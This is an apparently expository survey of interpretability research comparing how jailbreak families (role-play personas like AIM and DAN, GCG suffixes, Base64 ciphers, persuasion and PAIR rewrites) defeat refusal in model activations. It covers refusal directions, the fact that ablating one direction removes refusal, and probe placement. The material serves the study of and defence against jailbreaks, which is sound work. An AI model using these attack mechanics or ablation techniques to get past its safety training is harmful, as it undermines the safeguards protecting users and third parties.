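# Methods for comparing jailbreak mechanisms in language model activations

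## Jailbreaks, refusal and what activations record

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request it would refuse if the user asked plainly. Developers train chat models to decline requests for things like malware or help with fraud, and users have been finding ways around that training since the first public chatbots. Some users cast the model as a character without rules, some write the request in a cipher, and others append a string of apparent gibberish found by a computer search. These prompts look very different from one another. To study whether they also work differently inside the model, researchers record activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes as it processes a prompt, and compare them across attacks.

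*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. Researchers can then run the model on both prompts and see what changed. This definition includes failed attempts, whereas *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) uses "jailbreak" only for changes to a prompt that produce a harmful answer the model had previously refused to give. A study that averages over all attempts and one that averages only over successes can therefore report results for the same jailbreak that are based on different sets of prompts.

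### The prompt as the model receives it

A chat model continues a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation or special control markers. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind the Transformers software library, explains that a conversation also reaches the model as such a sequence. A chat template adds the control markers that show where each message starts and who wrote it. Templates differ between models, even between those that share a base model.

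*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) divides the formatted prompt into three parts. The system tokens come first and hold general directions for the model's conduct. The instruction tokens follow and contain the user's text. The closing template tokens then end the user's message and open the model's reply. Meta illustrates the format of its Llama 3.1 models with a harmless question about France. The table labels each token of that prompt and describes the control markers in words.

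| Position from the end | Token | Part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| earlier | start-of-text marker, system header, "You are a helpful assistant", end-of-message marker | system text |
| earlier | header that announces the user | opening template |
| −12 | What | instruction |
| −11 | is | instruction |
| −10 | the | instruction |
| −9 | capital | instruction |
| −8 | of | instruction |
| −7 | France | instruction |
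| −6 | ? | instruction (last instruction token) |
| −5 | end-of-message marker | closing template |
| −4 | marker that opens a header | closing template |
| −3 | the word "assistant" | closing template |
| −2 | marker that closes a header | closing template |
| −1 | blank line | closing template (last template token) |

According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a Llama 3 prompt always ends with the user's message and then the assistant header, so the five closing tokens are the same whatever the user asks. The last of these is a blank line at position −1, from which the model begins its reply. Hugging Face warns that without the closing tokens, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

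### One vector per token, layer by layer

Each token enters the model as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up for that token. A stack of layers then adds to the list, one layer after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have written. If x with subscript i and superscript l stands for the vector of token i at the start of layer l, the update is

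$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

Attn is the attention step, which moves information from earlier tokens into token i. MLP is a feed-forward network that transforms the vector of token i without using other tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

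The subscript 1:i means that the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The activation at "capital" therefore cannot reflect "France", and the question mark is the first position where the activation can reflect the whole request. Kumar and Ahuja ignore the system tokens because their activations are the same whatever the user writes. The closing template tokens are identical in every prompt, so any difference between two activations there must come from the preceding text, but it may come from that text's length or topic as easily as from its harmfulness.

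Elhage and colleagues also point out that the architecture does not single out individual coordinates of the residual stream. If the whole space were rotated, and the matrices that read from it and write to it were rotated to match, the model would behave as before. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the space instead of meaningful single numbers, on the working hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions. In a model of 32 layers, the twelve tokens from "What" to the blank line give 384 activations to search.

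### Attack families

Researchers group jailbreaks into families by technique, but the groupings vary. *TERM* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak defence, tests seven families, while *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses three. Five kinds recur often enough to need introducing.

Role-play attacks ask the model to speak as a character or to treat the request as part of a story. AIM, a widely circulated persona, presents the model as an unfiltered and amoral assistant. Role-play attacks are useful for experiments because the harmful request usually stays legible inside the fiction. As *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) observes, a researcher can vary the context and hold the request fixed.

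Optimized suffix attacks append a string to an unchanged request. The best-known method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), needs access to the model's weights and alters the string token by token to make a compliant reply more likely. The resulting string is mostly unreadable. Encoding attacks hide the request itself by writing it in a cipher, Base64 (a standard scheme for writing data as plain characters) or another language, and rely on the model to decode it.

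Style and format attacks set rules for the reply, such as how it must open or which words it may use, that an ordinary refusal would break. Rewriting attacks rephrase the request in fluent prose. Some use persuasion techniques, and others, such as AutoDAN, search automatically for readable wording that works.

These differences affect the measurement. In a suffix attack, the last instruction token belongs to the suffix rather than the request. In a cipher attack, the prompt may contain no readable harmful words.

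### Refusal training and two hypotheses about its failure

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and, in safety training, to refuse certain categories of request, typically using human preferences or feedback from another AI system as the training signal. Wei and colleagues proposed two ways this training can fail.

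Wei and colleagues call one cause of jailbreaks competing objectives. A model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these objectives against each other. In their example, a prompt tells the model to open its reply with a cheerful, innocuous phrase. Training discourages the model from refusing an instruction that looks harmless, so it writes the phrase. Refusals rarely follow such a phrase in the pretraining text, so the model goes on to answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with a bare greeting, GPT-4 stopped producing the restricted content. Role-play and style attacks also exploit competing objectives.

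The other hypothesis is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model has abilities that refusal training didn't cover. A large model learns Base64 in pretraining and can follow instructions written in it, but it has probably never been trained on a refusal of one. Jailbreaks that encode or translate a request are the standard examples.

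A single attack can draw on both failures. Wei and colleagues found that Base64 attacks worked far better when the reply was encoded as well as the request. They took this as a sign that the opening of the reply guides refusal, and the cheerful phrase exploits the same effect.

To test the hypotheses, they used them to build new attacks and ran these on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, the strong models of early 2023. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the prompts evaluated, including all 32 in a set adapted from the developers' own safety tests. This is good evidence that the hypotheses are useful for finding attacks, but it reveals little about what happens inside the network, because they could reach the models only through a chat interface. Each hypothesis does suggest what might happen there. If objectives compete, the model might represent a request as harmful and comply anyway.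 If safety training fails to generalize, the model might not represent the harm at all, or might represent it without any link to refusal. Activations could in principle distinguish these cases, and much of the work on comparing attack families starts from this idea.

Research on jailbreaks still usually refers to these two hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent explanation of failures that researchers still understand poorly, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also starts from them.

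### The refusal direction and the harmfulness direction

To look for such traces one needs something to look for, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, supplied the most influential candidate. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, with no jailbreaks among them, and averaged the activations of each group at every layer and every closing template token. Subtracting one mean from the other gives a candidate vector for each combination of layer l and position i:

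$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x_i^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{t \in N} x_i^{(l)}(t),$$

where H is the harmful set and N the harmless one. Then they tried the candidates out on held-out instructions. They kept the vector whose removal reduced refusals of harmful requests the most, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and that removing it barely changed the model's behaviour on harmless ones. Removal here means directional ablation. With r̂ as the vector scaled to length one, every activation x becomes

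$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x,$$

so that nothing along that direction is left at any layer or token.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" introduced the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations whose removal suppresses refusal and whose addition induces it. In all 13 open chat models tested, the largest with 72 billion parameters, ablating a single direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

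The averages compare harmful with harmless prompts, regardless of whether the model refused them. Researchers call the resulting vector a "refusal" direction because of its effect when they intervene on it, but Arditi and colleagues concede that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also uses the term "refusal direction", but computes it by subtracting the mean for prompts that the model did not refuse from the mean for prompts that it did.

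A harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless requests in activation space, regardless of how the model responds to them. Ball and colleagues compute theirs at the last instruction token, using harmful questions paired with harmless rewrites that keep most of the wording. As a check, they add the direction to the activations on harmless questions and find that the model refuses. This is some evidence that the direction represents harmfulness, but inducing refusal this way is also half of the test that defines a refusal direction.

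Zhao and colleagues argue that the two directions are nevertheless distinct, with harmfulness encoded mainly at the last instruction token and refusal at the last template token. They found that models refuse less when the closing template tokens are missing. Without those tokens, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96% to 58.9%. The model had the whole request either way, so some of what produces refusal seems to arise only at the closing tokens.

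Their more telling experiment compares the effects of the two directions. They took a harmless instruction and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The correct answer is no. Steering along the harmfulness direction (adding its vector while the model runs) changed the answer to yes, while steering along the refusal direction left it at no. If both vectors encoded the same concept, they should have shifted the answer the same way.

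The distinction between harmfulness and refusal may also resolve an early disagreement about suffix attacks. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while random suffixes of equal length did not. They noted the contrast with earlier work, in which suffixes left the representation of harmfulness mostly intact. Both findings can be right if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. However, the suffix result comes from one adversarial suffix and one small model, and later work such as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds several refusal directions where Arditi and colleagues described one.

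### Two answers to the same question

Researchers have used these tools to study whether attack families defeat refusal in the same way, and they disagree. Ball and colleagues infer a common mechanism because they find that different families shift activations in similar directions, and that subtracting one family's shift also blocks other families. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, infer distinct mechanisms. They train probes, small classifiers that predict from activations whether an attack will succeed, and find that the probes often fail on families absent from their training data.

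The choice of material explains little of this difference, since both groups drew attacks from the collection in *Jailbroken* and both studied Llama 3.2 3B, among other models. Their measurements differ more. Ball and colleagues read activations at the last instruction token and compare a request with its jailbroken version, while Kirch and colleagues read activations at the final token of the prompt and compare successful attempts with failed ones. Both findings could be true of the same model.

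## What "the same mechanism" can mean

The disagreement between Ball et al. and Kirch et al. depends partly on what "the same mechanism" means, which researchers have not settled. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that a mechanism in the causality literature is the chain of causes leading to an effect, while interpretability researchers have no standard meaning for "mechanistic". Comparisons of jailbreaks use at least four notions of sameness, and two attacks can be the same under one and different under another.

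### Four notions of sameness

Geometric sameness means that two attacks shift activations in similar directions. High cosine similarity between their jailbreak vectors at a given layer and token is evidence for it, provided it clearly exceeds their similarity to a control vector from a prompt change that does not jailbreak the model. Ball and colleagues used translation into Italian, which had failed as a jailbreak, as one such control. If the attacks are no more similar to each other than to the control, that counts against geometric sameness. The result applies only to the layer and token measured.

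Predictive sameness means that one readout, a fixed rule that turns an activation into a score, predicts success for both attacks. Suppose one probe is trained on attack A and another on attack B, and both are tested on B. If they separate B's successes from its failures about equally well, the result supports predictive sameness. If the probe trained on A performs at chance and the probe trained on B works, the result is evidence against it. Without the probe trained on B, the failure of the probe trained on A is hard to interpret. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent, since a different probe might find it.

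Finding a separate probe that works on each attack does not show that the attacks share a mechanism. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small language model with a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. In both versions, activations perfectly separated reasoning problems from factual questions (AUROC 1.00), but the separating directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.45 across versions. The experiment covered one model and no jailbreaks, and the prompts were easy to tell apart, since a classifier using only their vocabulary reached 0.99. Still, it shows that information can remain readable while the direction that carries it changes.

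Effect sameness, which Ball and colleagues call "effect similarity", means that one intervention reverses both attacks. If it holds, subtracting a vector derived from one attack should make the model refuse prompts on which the other attack had succeeded, and a random vector of the same length should not work as well. If the intervention restores refusal under one attack but the other still succeeds, that is evidence against effect sameness. Researchers should check that the model actually refuses, because noise that garbles the answer also lowers the attack success rate.

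Component sameness means that both attacks work through the same parts of the network, which may be attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention step), MLPs, interpretable features, or the paths that connect them. To test for it, researchers replace the activations of a few components with those from the plain request. Restoring refusal under both attacks with the same components is evidence for component sameness, while needing different components for each attack is evidence against it.

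Having the same components comes closest to the causal meaning of "the same mechanism", and behaviour alone cannot establish it. Mueller describes a small model, Pythia 70M, continuing a numbered list with "4". Earlier researchers had found that two mechanisms produce this seemingly single behaviour. One promotes the next item in any ordered list, and the other copies elements from earlier lists in the text.

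### Two attacks with different causes and the same result

A constructed case shows how the notions come apart. Suppose that at an early layer one component of a model writes a harmfulness signal h, and another writes a blocking signal b when the prompt's wording discourages refusal. At a late layer, a third component reads both and writes a refusal signal

$$r = h\,(1-b),$$

and the model refuses when r is close to 1. Attack A hides the harm from the model, as a cipher might. Attack B leaves the harm recognized but blocks refusal.

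| Prompt | Harmfulness h | Block b | Refusal r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attack A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Attack A resembles what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization, and attack B resembles what they call competing objectives. Zhao and colleagues describe separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which makes something like B plausible in a real model.

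At the early layer the activations contain only h and b. Relative to the plain request, A shifts them by (−1, 0) and B by (0, 1). These vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. At the late layer the refusal signal joins the other two, since the residual stream keeps what earlier components wrote. The shifts are now (−1, 0, −1) for A and (0, 1, −1) for B, which gives

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{(-1)(0) + (0)(1) + (-1)(-1)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5.$$

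Ball and colleagues found average similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 in four models. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such values are very unlikely to arise by chance, so the attacks they studied share something. But A and B have a similarity of 0.5 even though they share only the loss of the refusal signal. If that signal were three times as large, their similarity would be 0.9.

Suppose a failed attempt leaves every signal at its value for the plain request. A probe trained on A at the early layer predicts success when h is low. Under B, h is always 1, so the probe gives every attempt the same score and performs at chance.

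At the late layer, A's successes differ from its failures in both h and r, so the training data don't determine which one matters. A probe that weights them equally, with the score −h − r, gives B's successes −1 and its failures −2. It ranks every success above every failure, so its AUROC is 1. But the natural cut-off, halfway between A's successes and failures, is also −1, the same score as B's successes, so accuracy on B could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. A probe that relies on h alone would fail on B at the late layer too.

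Interventions also distinguish the attacks at the early layer but not at the late layer. At the early layer, restoring the harmfulness signal reverses only A, because under B the block still holds r at zero. Removing the block reverses only B. Replacing the output of the harmfulness component or the blocking component gives the same two results, so the attacks work through different components at this stage. At the late layer, subtracting either attack's vector returns r to 1 under both attacks, and so does replacing the output of the refusal component.

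| Notion | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric sameness | different (cosine 0) | partly the same (cosine 0.5) |
| Predictive sameness | different | the same if the readout uses r |
| Effect sameness | different | the same |
| Component sameness | different | the same (the refusal component) |

A causal bottleneck, in Mueller's terminology, is a point that information must pass through to get from one part of a network to another. The refusal signal is a bottleneck here, so any successful attack must leave it weak. The two attacks look the same at the late layer because both succeeded. The refusal component works normally under both attacks, computing the same function as usual but on different inputs.

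The early result for effect sameness depends on how the block works. Suppose the block subtracts from harmfulness, so that r = max(h − b, 0). Subtracting A's early vector then also reverses B, because h rises to 2 and r becomes 2 − 1 = 1, which is full refusal. Subtracting B's early vector likewise reverses A. The two vectors are still perpendicular, and the attacks still have different causes. Subtracting A's vector overrides B's block without removing it, so an intervention can reverse an attack without undoing what the attack did.

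### From similar vectors to a shared mechanism

The argument that Ball and colleagues make for a shared mechanism can be laid out in four steps:

1. Attacks that work by a similar mechanism produce similar jailbreak vectors.
2. The jailbreak vectors of different attacks are in fact similar.
3. If the vectors are similar, subtracting one attack's vector should restore refusal under other attacks, and it does.
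4. Therefore the attacks share an underlying mechanism.

Ball and colleagues offer the first step as a hypothesis and support the second and third with measurements, but these data are not enough to establish the last. It infers a shared mechanism from similar vectors, which is the converse of the hypothesis. This inference also assumes that attacks with different mechanisms would not produce similar vectors or respond to the same steering, but A and B do both at the late layer. In their abstract, Ball and colleagues state the conclusion more cautiously, writing that attacks "may" share a mechanism.

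The steering result adds to the geometry because it is evidence that what the vectors share affects refusal. A cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 means an angle of roughly 50 to 60 degrees, so the steering test could easily have failed. If the vectors were almost identical, success across attacks would be expected, since subtracting either one would have almost the same effect on any prompt. The result does not show whether the shared part lies near the start or the end of the causal chain.

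The vectors come from a middle layer and from a token before the closing template, and Zhao and colleagues locate refusal mainly in that template. The vectors may therefore capture something earlier than the final refusal signal, which helps the case for a shared mechanism. However, Ball and colleagues subtract them at every token position, including the closing template, so the intervention could still act directly on refusal. A more decisive test would restore only the harmfulness signal and check whether both attacks fail, since A and B would give different results.

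Similarly, evidence for each step in a proposed mechanism does not establish that the first step causes the last. Even if an attack lowers the harmfulness signal, and this signal normally drives refusal, the attack may not work by lowering the signal. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder did not cause the survival, since the hiker would have lived without it.

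In the constructed model, B might also lower harmfulness a little, from 1 to 0.8, but refusal would still be zero because of the block. This possibility matters for the mechanism that Ball and colleagues favour, in which jailbreaks suppress the model's perception of harm. They found that effective jailbreaks lowered perceived harmfulness in most of their models, but the size of the drop was not clearly related to an attack's effectiveness.

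Kirch and colleagues' inference from failed probe transfer is valid in form, but it depends on the questionable premise that a probe trained on some attacks will work on any others that share their mechanism. A probe trained on A's late activations may rely on h and fail on B, even though r is present and would have predicted success for both.

### Comparing responses to many interventions

A stricter definition looks at a whole pattern of responses. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, developed one for comparing two trained models. Two image classifiers may be equally accurate although one relies on an object's shape and the other on the background. If a researcher randomizes the backgrounds, only the second gets worse. For a chosen set of such changes to the input, let I(θ) be those that do not increase the errors of the model with parameters θ, as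 measured by its loss. Two models are mechanistically similar when

$$\mathcal{I}(\theta_1) = \mathcal{I}(\theta_2).$$

This definition concerns models and changes to their inputs, so it needs adapting for jailbreaks. One way is to hold the model fixed, intervene on its activations, and let I(A) be the set of interventions that leave attack A's success unchanged. In the constructed model with the original formula for r, the interventions might be restoring harmfulness, removing the block and restoring refusal. I(A) then contains only removing the block, and I(B) contains only restoring harmfulness. The sets differ, so A and B are mechanistically dissimilar.

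The result depends on which interventions the set contains. If the set contained only restoring refusal, that intervention would reverse both attacks, and the attacks would count as similar. A steering vector that works on two attacks shows that they agree on one intervention, which is much weaker than agreement across a set that includes interventions designed to distinguish rival explanations.

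Lubana and colleagues also state that if two input changes each leave a model unaffected, the two together must as well, so researchers in their setting can test changes one at a time. This shortcut can fail for interventions on activations.

### When an intervention changes nothing

An effect is overdetermined when it has several causes and each would have been enough by itself. Yetman gives the example of a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. The house would still have burned if only one of them had happened, yet both were causes. Similarly, intervening on a model's activations may leave its behaviour unchanged even though those activations contributed to it.

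Suppose a third prompt combines attacks A and B, so that h is 0 and b is 1. Refusal doesn't return if a researcher only restores the harmfulness signal, because the block remains, or only removes the block, because the harmfulness signal is still missing. A researcher who tried each intervention separately would conclude that neither signal mattered, even though doing both restores refusal. Real attacks also combine techniques. One that Ball and colleagues used on Llama models sets up a hypothetical scenario, tells the model not to refuse and adds an optimized suffix.

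A null result is therefore ambiguous in comparisons between attacks. If an intervention reverses one attack but not another, the second attack may not use the targeted mechanism, or it may also use another mechanism that is sufficient by itself. Mueller recommends inserting a suspected cause as well as removing it. For the combined prompt, a researcher could start from the plain request and either lower harmfulness or add the block. Either change alone would stop the refusal, so the two tests would reveal both causes.

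How often this problem occurs is uncertain. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their contributions usually add up, so removing one has a measurable effect. Researchers have observed a related pattern called preemption, in which a backup component takes over only once the main one is disabled. To find the backup, they must remove the main component and search again.

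### Comparing attacks and comparing models

The comparisons so far vary the attack and keep the model fixed. Researchers who study jailbreak transfer ask whether an attack that works on one model will also work on another, and some compare the models' activations to find out. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) applied 33 attack strategies to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on 20 open models.

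Cosine similarity cannot compare activations directly across these models, because their vectors have different lengths and coordinates. Angell and colleagues instead gave every model the same 10,000 benign instructions and recorded the activation at the last template token, about 80% of the way through the layers. For each instruction they found the 100 others with the closest activations. If G₁ and G₂ are the sets of neighbour links in two models, their similarity is

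$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|},$$

the share of all links that appear in both. They then measured how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. Prediction was never poor for highly similar pairs of models, although it was also good for some dissimilar pairs. Training one model to imitate another's answers to benign prompts made the two more similar and increased transfer between them, which suggests that similarity is more than a by-product.

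The published version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), adds that persona attacks transfer between models far more often than cipher attacks. This difference does not show whether two attack families work the same way inside any one model. Two persona attacks could both transfer widely even if one hides the harm and the other blocks refusal, and two attacks that share a mechanism in one model could both fail on another.

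*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) connects transfer more directly to activations. It analyzes 10,000 optimized suffixes per model and reports that suffixes that transferred tended to shift activations both against the refusal direction and at right angles to it. Any attack might produce the first shift while suppressing refusal, as A and B both do. The second shift could be specific to suffixes or common to several families of attacks, and finding out which requires comparing suffixes with other attacks in the same model.

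## Choosing the layer and the token position

The two constructed attacks in the previous section looked different at an early layer and alike at a late one. The token position where researchers read activations can affect the comparison just as much. Studies of jailbreaks have used the last instruction token, the last template token, an average over all instruction tokens, and tokens in the model's reply. Each choice leaves out different information depending on the attack family.

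### What each position can reflect

With causal attention, activations at a token cannot depend on later text, so an attack can change activations only from the point where its text begins. A suffix comes after the request, so the model computes the same activations for the request tokens with or without the suffix. The jailbreak vector at those tokens is therefore zero at every layer, however well the attack works. A role-play attack that puts its story before the request can change the activations at every request token.

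Ball and colleagues read activations at the last instruction token, using a middle layer and checking others. Activations at this position miss anything the model computes only at the closing template tokens. The last instruction token also varies between attacks. It is the last word of the request if a role-play prompt ends with the request, but a fragment of gibberish in a suffix attack.

The model begins its reply from the last template token, so activations there tend to separate prompts by what the model is about to do. Two attacks may look alike there simply because both succeeded, as at the late layer of the constructed model. Researchers can average over layers to avoid choosing one, but this can hide an effect confined to a few layers. If they average the activations themselves, the layers with the longest vectors (usually the late ones) affect the average most.

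Averaging over all instruction tokens uses the whole prompt but dilutes local signals. For example, if every token of a ten-token request scores 1 for harmfulness and a role-play attack adds 90 tokens that score 0, the average falls from 1 to 0.1 even though the request's tokens still score 1.

Activations at reply tokens can reflect both the prompt and what the model has written so far. They can reveal a harm signal that is present while the model complies, but they are poor evidence of how the model processed the request before replying, because the harmful reply could have produced the signal.

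In the constructed model, comparing attacks at two different positions can also lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the model encodes harmfulness h and the blocking signal b at the instruction tokens, and computes refusal r = h(1 − b) only at the last template token. A role-play attack tells a story before the request and lowers h from 1 to 0. A suffix attack leaves h at 1 and raises b from 0 to 1 at the end of the suffix. The table gives each attack's shift in (h, b, r) relative to the plain request.

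| Position | Role-play attack | Suffix attack | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | undefined |
| Last instruction token | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Last template token | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | 1 |

The attacks look identical at the last template token and unrelated at the last instruction token, and both measurements are correct. If attention also copied h to the last template token, the role-play shift there would be (−1, 0, −1) and the similarity would drop to 0.71. The result at a single position therefore also depends on how much information the model carries forward to it from earlier tokens.

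### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues provide the main evidence that real models divide the two signals between positions in roughly this way. At each layer of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, they computed one mean activation for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that it accepted. These groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so a gap between them could reflect either. Cases where the model accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one can help distinguish the two. Llama 3, for example, refused a question about how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy.

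For each mismatched instruction, Zhao and colleagues calculated whether its activation was closer to the mean of the harmful group or the mean of the harmless group. At the last instruction token, accepted harmful instructions were on average closer to the harmful group and refused harmless ones to the harmless group, in all three models and across layers. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and the instructions were grouped by whether the model refused them. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2.

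They also tested the neighbouring tokens, from two before the last instruction token to the end of the template, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mismatch grouped by harmfulness in every model.

To score individual prompts, they averaged over all L layers. The harmfulness score is

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(x_{\text{inst}}^{(l)},\mu_{\text{harmful}}^{(l)}\big)-\cos\big(x_{\text{inst}}^{(l)},\mu_{\text{harmless}}^{(l)}\big)\Big],$$

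where x is the activation at the last instruction token and each μ is a group mean. The refusal score has the same form but uses the last template token and the means for refused and accepted instructions. A positive score means that the prompt is closer to the harmful or refused group. Zhao and colleagues concede that zero may not be the right cut-off, since the groups overlap.

Steering tests whether these differences affect behaviour. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction from layer 9 to the activations of harmless instructions produced refusals in up to 94% of cases, and adding the refusal direction from layer 11 produced them in up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

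Because both directions can cause refusal, the evidence for separating them comes from the test described earlier, in which the model answers "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether a prompt could cause harm. For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction did not. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a push towards refusal would also favour "No". Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless instructions was more informative, as it tended to produce "Certainly". If the subtraction had lowered perceived harm, the answer would have stayed at "No", so the refusal direction seems to control the form of the reply.

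Another weakness of the comparison is that the two conditions differ in which tokens are steered as well as in which vector is used. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They applied the refusal direction to the whole input, including the closing template, because it had almost no effect when applied only to the instruction tokens.

They then scored successful jailbreaks that used GCG suffixes, persuasive rewrites or fixed templates such as personas. Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but some of these prompts kept a high harmfulness score. Some persuasive rewrites had a negative harmfulness score, so the model may have represented them as harmless. The table gives the percentage of successful jailbreaks of each kind that a detector built on the harmfulness score labelled harmful.

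| Model | GCG suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

Persuasion lowers the score most often in the two Llama models, but templates do so in Qwen2, so an attack family can have different profiles in different models. The Llama 2 figures are weaker evidence, because a detector that labels most unfamiliar text harmful will also catch many jailbreaks. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the Llama 2 version of the detector correctly passed only 35.3% of the safe messages.

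### Harm signals that return during the reply

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using the same two positions. DAN ("do anything now") is a persona prompt. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request until the attack succeeds. CodeAttack hides the request in a code-completion task. The researchers projected the activations of successful prompts onto the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and onto the refusal direction at the last template token.

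They also computed a new pair of directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The reply's harmfulness direction runs from harmless replies to harmful ones, which they obtained by ablating the refusal direction. Its refusal direction runs from those harmful replies to refusals. The table gives the results for layer 27 of Llama.

| Attack | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Both signals in the reply |
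|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | present | suppressed | strong |
| PAIR | negative | present | strong |
| CodeAttack | close to harmless prompts | close to harmless prompts | weaker |

The first two rows roughly match what Zhao and colleagues found for templates and persuasive rewrites. PAIR, however, succeeded with the refusal signal present, which is puzzling because a successful attack would have to suppress that signal if refusal at the last template token were a bottleneck. Chua and colleagues also state as a general finding that successful attacks suppress refusal during the prompt. Either the model can comply despite the signal, or the direction they measured does not capture everything that produces refusal.

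The separation is less clear on Qwen. At a single late layer, DAN and PAIR both have moderate to high values on both measures, although PAIR's harmfulness is still below zero in the profile over all layers.

The strong signals in the reply suggest that the model registers harmful content as it writes it, even after an attack such as PAIR has hidden the harm in the prompt. A researcher who compared DAN and PAIR only during the reply would find them alike and miss how they differ in the prompt. The reply signals need to be read with caution because Chua and colleagues plot each category at the token where its signal peaks, so the reading position depends on the quantity being measured. They also describe CodeAttack inconsistently. In their results, they report a moderate signal in the reply, distinct from that of harmless text, but in their discussion of limitations they write that the model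 treats the attack as fully benign in both the prompt and the reply.

The choice of token matters within the reply too. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) compared activations at two positions every 25 tokens in harmful and harmless replies: the last generated token and a copy of the assistant header inserted after it. Linear classifiers trained on the header activations distinguished harmful from harmless replies with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families, substantially better than classifiers trained on the last generated token. But inserting a header changes the input, so the header activations reflect what the model computes at the start of a new turn, which may not be present during ordinary generation.

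### What a reading at the final token misses

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested how well probes at the final prompt token recognize harmful requests inside jailbreaks. He trained the probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then applied them to held-out harmful requests with and without jailbreak templates. He measured false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled harmful.

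| Prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Harmless XSTest questions | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |

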